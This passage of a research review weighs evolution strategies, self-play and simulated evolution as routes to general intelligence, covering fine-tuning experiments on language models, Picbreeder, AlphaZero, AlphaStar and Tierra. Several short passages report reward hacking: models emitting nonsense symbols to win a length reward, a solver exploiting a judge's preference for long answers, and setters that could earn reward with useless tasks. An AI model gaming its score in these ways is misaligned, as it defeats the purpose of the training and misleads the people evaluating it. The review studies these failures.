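All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run, which seems to have given reinforcement learning an advantage.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols, unless they were also penalised for drifting away from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy favours parameter settings whose neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one exact setting gets little reward. That's plausible, but they didn't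 test it directly.

These experiments don't compare selection with gradient descent in general, because GRPO also selects among many trials and both methods use only a score as feedback. The evolutionary method varies the model's parameters, while GRPO varies its answers. Every model had also already learned language and arithmetic through gradient descent.

### Replications and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues' large lead on Countdown hasn't held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy against a different implementation of GRPO. Two of their models also appear in the original experiment:

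| Countdown accuracy (%) | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

GRPO did far better the second time with both models, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four mathematics and reasoning tasks, usually by about four points or less.

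Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got the opposite result with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. After 300 updates, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 updates, it was slightly ahead on three but nearly seven points behind on chemistry. The two methods seem about equally good at this kind of fine-tuning, and which does better seems to depend on the model and the settings.

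The evolution strategy preserves a model's existing abilities less well than GRPO does. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with each method and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With the evolution strategy, the model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level under GRPO.

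Hoy and colleagues explain why the evolution strategy changes a model so much. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the task. The scores give no guidance there, so the changes wander at random and accumulate. With N copies, d parameters, T updates and a step size of α, the squared distance travelled should be about

α² × d × T / N

The model has about four billion parameters, and the experiment used 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075. For 100 updates, the formula predicts a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. After training on four tasks in turn, with 400 updates in total, the predicted distance was 173 and the measured distance was 173.00. The model trained with GRPO had moved only 1.84.

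The evolution strategy reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the model's score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Running 300 updates per task instead of 100 made the model much worse at the tasks it had learned earlier.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving a model's parameters a long way causes forgetting. They found that a small set of the larger parameter changes produces nearly all the improvement, and that with suitable training settings their models mostly kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and both Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues did use only 200 examples per task. Forgetting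 therefore looks more like a practical risk that developers can reduce than a basic flaw in the method.

Ba and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy had an advantage in variety. GRPO improved a model's single answers more, but the evolution strategy did better on average when a model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one correct answer. In the easier of their two set-ups, GRPO left the model worse than it was before training at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons.

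Part of their explanation is that different copies succeed on different questions. If one copy has a 90% chance of solving a problem and another has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. With two tries from a single model that has a 50% chance, it is only 75%. They prove that some of this benefit can pass to the updated model under certain conditions. This favours a varied population, although theirs lasts for only one update before becoming a single network.

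### Why thirty copies can be enough

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that an update based on 30 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable on large language models.

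The experiments show that they can work anyway. Irrelevant movement reduces progress only where the score curves, and according to Dailey and colleagues, a language model tolerates a great deal of it. Once there are enough copies to make that loss negligible, adding more brings almost no further benefit. In their Sudoku experiment, this happened at about 30 copies.

They also found that for most of a training run, all 30 copies performed worse than the model they came from, yet the model still improved.

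Suppose a model solves 70% of the training problems, while randomly changed copies of it average 61% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even the best copy is almost certainly worse than the original. But the random changes all have nearly the same length, so the damage from curvature is similar for every copy, and subtracting the average score removes it. The remaining differences give some information about which directions improve the score.

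With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, the model's combined step is then about an eleventh as long as each copy's random change. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the 9-point loss shrinks by a factor of 120, to 0.075 points. If the uphill slope accounts for a fraction f of the variance in the copies' scores, the step gains about f points, so the model improves if f is more than 0.075.

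Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because noise obscured the small differences in score. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, after shrinking its change to the size of a normal step. The model learned, but clearly less well than with all 30.

This matters for the population claim because the method closer to selection in the narrow sense, keeping the best candidate, performed worse here. The standard version keeps none of its candidates. It uses them to measure a slope, including the bad ones, which show which directions to avoid. It depends on many trials, so it fits the trial claim, but nothing in it resembles a lineage that inherits successful variations.

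Pretraining probably makes the search easier too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to pretrained models and found that the proportion that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. They then drew up to 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50, and had the resulting models vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation, though running 50 models takes more computation per answer.

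A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that random changes to a network can yield good guesses after it has been trained on varied data. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines. Random changes to that network produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a straight line well. Random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its output. A network trained only on straight lines was already close to perfect, so random changes couldn't improve it.

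However, the idea that good specialists surround a pretrained model may be wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and added a random bias to its scores for each possible next word. With selection and voting, this matched or beat Gan and Isola's method on most reasoning tasks. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers and voting.

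*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a test that drew 300 random changes for each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on a set of problems, and tried those 20 on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes still helped, and in six models none did.

On either account, if a frozen model can reach the right answer with a little random bias and a vote, it had already gained most of the ability it needed from gradient descent before the search began.

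But a small population can work without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues trained an image recogniser from random starting values with a population of 16, and saw the same pattern, in which the copies were worse but the model improved. The recogniser had only 60,000 parameters and read handwritten digits, so this doesn't show that 16 copies could train a language model from scratch.

### Pretraining without gradients

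In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with an evolution strategy. Their method, EGGROLL, makes very large populations practical. A square block of parameters 4,096 wide contains about 16.8 million numbers, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a separate random change for each one in every copy of the model. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, so 8,192 numbers describe the change to the whole block. This makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

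Sarkar and colleagues evolved a language model that did all its calculations in whole numbers, which makes backpropagation awkward because a whole number can't change by a tiny amount. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The finished model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. These scores are equivalent to choosing among 10.6 and 12 equally likely bytes, respectively.

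This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't strictly require gradients. It is much weaker evidence that evolution strategies are better at it, because the comparison was between a recurrent network using integers and a transformer using floating-point numbers. The largest population also reportedly took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation baseline. Both scores are poor, since large language models score below one bit per byte on ordinary English text.

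Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations, while Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models successfully with a population of 30. This fits the idea that searching by random changes is much easier after gradient descent has found a good starting point.

Kaya and Hashemi later made EGGROLL more efficient for fine-tuning. EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests it once and compares the score with the average score of the other copies. Given equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it gained 7.9 points on school mathematics problems and 8.1 on harder ones. All these tests used EGGROLL as the baseline, so they don't show any advantage over backpropagation.

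Kaya and Hashemi also found a theoretical weakness in the compressed changes. They constructed an artificial example in which EGGROLL's average update pushes the parameters away from the best solution. This can't happen when the score follows a simple quadratic curve, and they don't claim it happens often in practice.

Evolution strategies may be most useful for objectives that gradient methods handle badly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and separately asked whether it knew the answers. They chose an evolution strategy because the reward depended on both replies, and backpropagation can't trace a gradient through two separate runs. On a scale where 0 means a model's claims to know an answer are no better than chance, a three-billion-parameter model improved from 0.29 to 1.02. OpenAI's much larger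 GPT 5.2 scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning can also work from a score, however, and could in principle treat the two replies as a single attempt.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Test scores don't show how a network produces its answers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that evolved and gradient-trained networks can give identical output while working very differently inside.

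The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a computer-generated group, and the site bred new pictures from those. They could also start from a picture someone else had published. Picbreeder had no overall goal, and over time visitors found pictures that looked like butterflies, apples and skulls.

A small neural network draws each picture. It takes the position of a point and its distance from the centre, and gives the colour at that point. Breeding changes the network's connections and can add neurons. This kind of network is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can plot a single neuron's activity across all the points as a picture.

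Kumar and colleagues took the network behind a Picbreeder skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw exactly the same skull. It succeeded, but its neurons looked nothing like the evolved ones. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly parts, such as symmetric patterns that later neurons reuse, while the neurons in the gradient-trained network show irregular fragments that add up to the right picture.

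They call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces. For example, it might learn to add numbers once for calculus and again for physics, so improving one wouldn't help the other. "Entangled" means ideas that should be separate interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each idea once and keeps different ideas apart.

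Changing a single connection shows how the two networks differ. The evolved network's picture tends to vary in a way that makes sense and still looks like a skull, while the gradient-trained network's picture tends to break up incoherently. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and continuing to learn, especially on subjects people have written little about.

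So far this is only a possibility. The networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. The skull picture came from the open-ended search, so an orderly way of drawing it existed, but many other images may have no such solution. People also chose which pictures survived. They could recognise a half-formed face and decide to develop it, so the search was already guided by general intelligence.

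Kumar and colleagues think fractured networks may come from training towards one fixed target, rather than from gradient descent itself, and they expect evolutionary algorithms to produce them under the same conditions. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, describe an earlier experiment in which evolution failed to recreate Picbreeder images when each image was its only goal, while gradient descent can recreate them well using a network of fixed design.

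The comparison therefore changes at least two things at once, the search method and the presence of a target. Separating their effects would require a version of gradient descent that explores without a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues note that nobody has established one. Until someone does, the skull is some evidence for open-ended search but very little evidence that populations are essential.

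### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues tested how much the human visitors mattered by replacing them with vision-language models, which can interpret pictures and text. They kept the breeding system close to the original. In each session, a model picked a starting picture, chose parents from groups of 15 pictures for 20 generations, and published a result with a title. Ten models worked in parallel from a shared archive.

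The models found recognisable objects, but Earle and colleagues judged the human archive more diverse and evocative. People also made bigger leaps between subjects. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. One of the models' lines reached a car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

Their measurements suggest that the models' choices contributed little to variety. The score for how widely the archive spreads over different kinds of image was 0.614 in the standard set-up and 0.610 when every action was random. The corresponding scores for variety of subject matter were 0.696 and 0.700. The models' choices did produce slightly more pictures of recognisable everyday objects.

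Giving the models different personalities increased variety more. With 1,000 personalities, the score for visual variety rose to 0.665 and the score for variety in subject matter rose to 0.734, although more nondescript and noisy pictures also spread through the archive. Some randomness in the choices also increased variety, but a longer memory of past steps mostly didn't.

Mutation, inheritance and a growing archive were therefore not enough to reproduce what people had done with a very similar system. This counts against the idea that open-ended selection is sufficient by itself, at least over a few thousand publications. The results depend heavily on who or what selects. Earle and colleagues weren't trying to reproduce the orderly networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether those also depended on human taste.

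### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Some of the order in the evolved skull may come from its wiring. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other connections to random strengths, and trained it by gradient descent. The new network developed partly orderly features, many of them symmetric. So gradient descent can produce some of the same structure if it starts with the right connections, though here those connections came from evolution.

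Do and colleagues then looked for a way to find good wiring without evolution. They trained a fully connected network, removed neurons whose activity closely resembled that of another neuron in the same layer, retrained the rest, and repeated these steps. This reduced one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made its features noticeably tidier.

To measure the improvement, the researchers changed each connection slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the proportion of connections for which it did. Only the new method scored above zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero.

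The score also depended on the number of layers. It peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks, so someone has to try several depths to find the best one. That is selection in the narrow sense, but it chooses among a few designs, and gradient descent still sets the strengths of the connections. Like Kumar and colleagues, Do and colleagues worked with small networks that draw pictures, and didn't test the transformers that language models use.

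*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) also proves mathematically that plain gradient descent is sometimes biased toward an orderly solution. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Suppose such a network receives two numbers, x and y, and must return x. Two neurons are enough, one for positive values of x and one for negative values.

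With four neurons, there are infinitely many perfect solutions, and some are needlessly complicated. For example, one pair of neurons could compute x + y, another could compute x − y, and the network could average the two. The average is always x, the correct answer, but the network has split x into two pieces and mixed both with the irrelevant y, which makes this a small example of a fractured entangled representation.

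Tsikouras and colleagues proved that if all the connections start weak enough, gradient descent brings every neuron close to the simple solution. While the network's output is still close to zero, the target pulls each neuron in the useful direction and nothing pulls it towards y. The neurons therefore line up before they grow strong, and stay lined up as they grow. This requires no penalty on complicated solutions and no selection among different networks.

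The proof covers only targets that are simple weighted sums of the inputs, with randomly distributed inputs and a small enough starting scale. Language has far more structure, and a large network might still learn it in fragments. But the result rules out the strongest worry, that gradient descent towards a fixed target always leaves a network in disorder.

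## Experiments with self-play

In the experiments with evolution strategies, researchers chose nearly every task in advance. Self-play leaves them less to choose because the learner competes against a copy of itself, which gets stronger whenever the learner does. This is an easy way to approximate the rising difficulty that predators and prey create for each other.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from random starting parameters, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training goes like this:

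1. Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 800 simulations from the current position. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search hasn't tried much yet.
2. The program chooses its move with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried each one.
3. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
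4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's, and its estimates get closer to the actual result.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search tries them 160, 560 and 80 times, so the training target is 20%, 70% and 10%. Gradient descent then raises the network's score for the second move and lowers the other two, changing the three scores in the ratio −3 to 4 to −1. A better network guides the next search to better moves, which become the next targets.

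AlphaZero's trials are the games it plays against itself and the searches it runs during them. Selection happens in the search, which tests different moves and runs more simulations of the promising ones. The network learns by gradient descent, and there is only one network. In Barto's terms, the game result is a critic because it provides only a score. The search uses trial and error to produce a detailed answer for the network to copy in every position, so it serves as a teacher.

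AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also selected among networks. After each round of training, the new network played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped this step and kept updating a single network. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero clearly didn't need the selection step, though this result doesn't prove that the step was useless, because other things had changed too.

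In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours. If the games averaged 100 moves, its searches ran about 3.5 trillion simulations. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. This is one of the best examples for the claim that general intelligence requires many trials, but the trials were very easy to run because a computer can simulate a chess move perfectly in a tiny fraction of a second.

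*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the history of game programs as progress from specific towards "somewhat more general" intelligence. That is a fair description of the method, which worked for all three games with nearly the same settings. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess couldn't play Go.

### Going round in circles

AlphaZero always played against its latest version. This can fail in games where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem using rock-paper-scissors. A player training against rock learns to choose paper. The next version learns scissors and the one after that learns rock, so each version beats the last without being better overall.

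One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train each new player against all the earlier ones. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two methods are almost the same program, except that one puts all the weight on the newest opponent and the other spreads it evenly. Suppose the first player always chooses rock, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Each new player picks the move with the best total against the whole collection, and switches moves if there is a tie:

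| Earlier players | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total | New player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 2 paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 2 scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 3 scissors | 1 | −2 | 1 | Rock |

After 300 players, the collection contains 100 that choose rock, 101 that choose paper and 99 that choose scissors. The newest player is still as easy to beat as the first, but the collection helps because of its mixture. Someone who picks a player from it at random for each game is almost impossible to exploit, since even the best reply wins, on average, only one more game than it loses in every 300.

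### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has many such cycles, because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play didn't produce strong players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore trained a league in which some members only looked for weaknesses in the others (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). DeepMind compares these members to friends who help someone practise by playing the strategies that person handles badly.

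Twelve networks learned at once, all starting from networks trained to imitate human games:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters tried to beat only the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league periodically saved a frozen copy of each network as a permanent opponent, and after 44 days it had almost 900 players.

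The main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and most of the rest against past players, chosen mainly by difficulty. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. The exploiters often used x(1 − x) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents. The same quantity sets the speed of learning from a pass-or-fail score in the replicator equation.

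The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official game server. The imitation networks they started from already ranked above 84%.

The league is a population in a looser sense than a biological one. Every member learned by gradient descent from the results of its games, and none mutated or bred. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the league saved a copy and then reset the exploiter to the imitation network, whereas in evolution the winner would have reproduced.

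Vinyals and colleagues also ran shorter experiments to see which parts of the method mattered. Plain self-play produced highly rated agents, but they more often forgot how to beat their earlier versions. Learning from human games was critical because an agent that fights well with ground units does worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct actions needed to build and use them. Imitating human players gave the league a wide range of strategies that competition alone probably wouldn't have found.

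### When one network is enough

AlphaStar suggests that some games need a population of agents, but later results make this doubtful as a general rule. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared training methods on five large games with hidden information, measuring how much a perfect counter-strategy could gain against each trained player. Over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and similar ideas did no better than ordinary policy gradient methods. However, the games had to be small enough to compute a perfect counter-strategy, which nobody can do for StarCraft II.

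*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides the best counterexample in a complicated game. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. Plain policy-gradient self-play on four graphics processors produced a superhuman player in seven days. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent can't identify. Ataraxos also learned from scratch by self-play, and it searched ahead when it played.

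In rock-paper-scissors, a single network can avoid cycling through strategies without training against past opponents. The network can give each move a probability. If it learns against its own copy according to the replicator equation, the product of the three probabilities stays constant. A player that starts at 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors has a product of 0.024, so it circles forever around equal play, which has a product of 0.037, and never reaches it. But if training also gives a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, the product rises until all three are equal.

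A bonus or penalty of this kind is called regularization. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that policy gradient with regularization gets close to unexploitable play in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The time required grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of situations in the game, but that number can be astronomical. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* credits the success of Ataraxos to coordinating the strength of regularization with the size of each update.

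Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. Like a collection of old opponents, this average keeps some of the network's past, but it does so in a single network. A population therefore looks like one remedy for cycling and forgetting, useful in some games but unnecessary in others, which is a much weaker conclusion than the population claim.

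### Language models that set their own tasks

Go supplies a new problem whenever the opponent moves. Mathematics and programming don't, so most self-play with language models has one role that sets tasks and another that solves them. Reviews of earlier work by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, and Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe how the main systems differ:

| System | Source of the tasks | What checks the attempts |
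|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (2025) | The same model that solves them | Running the code |
| R-Zero (2025) | A second model with the same starting parameters | Agreement among the solver's own answers |
| SPIRAL (2025) | An opponent in a two-sided language game | The rules of the game |
| SPICE (2025) | A model that reads documents | Short answers that a rule can match |
| SCOPE (2026) | A model that reads documents | Marking criteria written from the document |
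| SPADE (2026) | The same model, writing small programs | Running the program |

SCOPE is for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as planning or writing a long explanation. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A solver, which doesn't see the article, searches for information and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model writes grading criteria from the article and checks the answer against them.

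The challenger's difficulty reward is highest when the solver meets half the criteria on average. It falls to 60% of the maximum if the average is 30% or 70%, and to zero if the solver meets none or all of the criteria. The solver's reward rises as it meets more criteria, with a penalty for very long answers. Gradient descent trains both using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that was the main alternative to evolution strategies in language-model fine-tuning.

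As a baseline, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models on about 9,000 tasks that people had collected. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Collected tasks | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

A fairly small model can generate tasks for itself that are about as useful as collected ones, as long as it has an encyclopedia to draw on.

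In SPADE, a single model acts as both designer and agent. The designer writes a program that implements a complete game or simulated set of tools, along with a hint. The agent tries the task with and without the hint. If its average score is 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, the gap is 0.35. A large gap means that the task is possible but the agent can't yet manage it without the hint. The designer's reward combines this gap with a larger bonus for tasks that the agent wins about half the time.

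Training a 30-billion-parameter model on SPADE's games raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. The best baseline, a fixed set of hand-made environments with adjustable difficulty, reached 53.0. The gain averaged 13.2 points on four kinds of reasoning puzzle that are fairly similar to the games, but only 2.9 points on the four tests of competition mathematics, science and programming, so the training transferred mostly to similar skills.

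These systems learn from many attempts, which fits the trial claim, but none of those in the table needs a breeding population. Their evidence on the open-environment claim is more mixed. The rules of Go never change, though some researchers call AlphaGo open-ended because its play kept surprising experts. SPADE's designer can in principle write any environment a program can express, so no person fixes each challenge beforehand. But people still chose the six kinds of skill it had to exercise, the documents it read and how it earned rewards. Liu and colleagues also point out that the designer can't write anything more complicated than its underlying model can express.

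### Why the training stalls

A challenger that stops improving soon runs out of useful tasks to set. Kwan and colleagues froze SCOPE's challenger after the first of three rounds. Qwen3-8B then improved by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the challenger kept learning. By the third round, the solver was meeting 71% of the criteria, so the tasks had become too easy.

A setter that keeps learning can fail in a different way. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently clever setter can earn its full reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing. If it asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss, for example, the solver will be right half the time forever, which looks like ideal difficulty. Chess and Go avoid this problem because an opponent can make the game hard only by playing well, and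 the solver learns from facing good moves. SPADE's hint partly deals with the problem, because no hint helps with a coin toss unless it gives the answer away, and the designer's instructions forbid that.

Tasks can also become repetitive. When Liu and colleagues removed SPADE's documents, the designer produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and the model's best average was 53.5 instead of 58.3. They then restored the documents but stopped training the designer and removed its memory of past environments. The tasks stayed varied, but the model's average fell to 40.5, almost ten points worse than before any training, so variety alone evidently isn't enough. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies tasks that only appear diverse as a major cause of collapse, and counters this by penalising repetition and comparing tasks by the skills they use.

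*Survive or Collapse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that self-play needs an outside check. A proposer wrote short programs, and a solver predicted what they would print. The experiment varied how each role earned its reward and whether the system ran the programs to filter what entered the training data. Without the filter, training collapsed permanently under every reward scheme. Giving the proposer access to the true answers didn't prevent the collapse, and it sped up the collapse when the solver still earned its reward from an internal signal. The same thing happened in a tiny artificial language for arithmetic, so the quirks of real code weren't the cause.

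Self-play seems to benefit from both checks and documents. Running code or applying the rules of a game catches mistakes, while documents bring in ideas that the model wouldn't have produced by itself. AlphaZero needed only the rules, perhaps because Go and chess contain far more good play than anyone has found. Language models seem to need documents as well, which contain what people have already discovered about the world. This supports a modest version of the open-environment claim, that a learner needs new information from outside itself. It doesn't show that this information has to come from a world nobody designed, since documents can also supply it.

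### Tasks without a reliable score

Unlike the rules of Go, a model acting as judge can reward answers for reasons other than their quality. SCOPE shows how quickly training can exploit this. The judge tended to prefer long answers. Without the length penalty, Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning to leave room for longer answers, and its average score ended at 32.8, below the 37.7 it had before training. Without the judge's check that tasks were relevant to their articles, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks and the score ended at 37.4. Both versions had looked fine for the first two rounds.

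*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the process that makes game programs inventive also leads to cheating. Training that rewards whatever scores well, regardless of what people normally do, can find brilliant moves, but it can also find clever ways to cheat if the score doesn't measure what the designers intended. The poker program Libratus, for example, beat champions in 2017 partly with unusually large bets that top players didn't use at the time.

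Better criteria improve the solver's results. When Kwan and colleagues replaced the eight-billion-parameter model that wrote the criteria with a four-billion-parameter one, the solver's average dropped by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the right topic would pass. Changing the size of the model that applied the criteria made little difference. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates the criteria during training and adds new ones to counter tricks that the judge detects. It also takes half the tasks in each step from an existing collection, so that the model doesn't train only on questions it generated.

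SCOPE also improved creative writing in all three models, although every task it trained them on came with an article to work from. Training on the collected tasks made two of the models worse at creative writing. SCOPE's gains are the best sign so far that skills from self-play can carry over to work with no right answer, but they were modest, at 3.5 to 5.4 points, and another language model scored the writing.

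The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the basic problems as still open for subjects where nothing outside the model can check an answer. The model that sets the tasks can't measure their difficulty, so they may swing between trivial and impossible, and it tends to leave out rare but demanding material such as subtle metaphors. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a curriculum from text games that a model scores using its own word probabilities. A new game is worth more if it improves play on the earlier games and teaches something they didn't. The formula also rewards improvement on external benchmarks, so people would still have to decide what counts as getting better.

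Self-play is hardest to apply to work like running a company, where results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the decisions being judged. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play a game of chess within seconds, and the rules determined who had won. A model can practise parts of running a company, like finding information or drafting a plan, but repeating the whole job millions of times would require a simulator that responds as real customers and competitors would.

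## Experiments with simulated evolution and generated environments

Researchers have been building simulated worlds since the early 1990s, though the inhabitants are much simpler than people. In some worlds a population has to survive, and in others a program invents tasks for an agent to learn. If selection in an open environment is sufficient for general intelligence, its first signs might appear in these worlds.

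### Tierra and its parasites

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote in the early 1990s, short programs copy themselves into a computer's memory and compete for space and processor time. Random errors change some of the copies. Ray set no goal, so a program succeeds by leaving copies before the system deletes it.

The programs can't overwrite one another, but they can run one another's instructions. A program finds its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a particular pattern, and the search may end inside a neighbour. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Mutation produced programs with only 45, which had lost the copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites spread because they were quick to copy, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to make the parasites copy the host.

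Tierra produced things nobody had designed, but it eventually stopped producing anything new, and so did the worlds that followed it. In their O'Reilly article, Stanley, Lehman and Soros discuss one called Geb, which passed the strictest version of a statistical test for open-ended evolution. Yet people watching these worlds could see little more than creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster.

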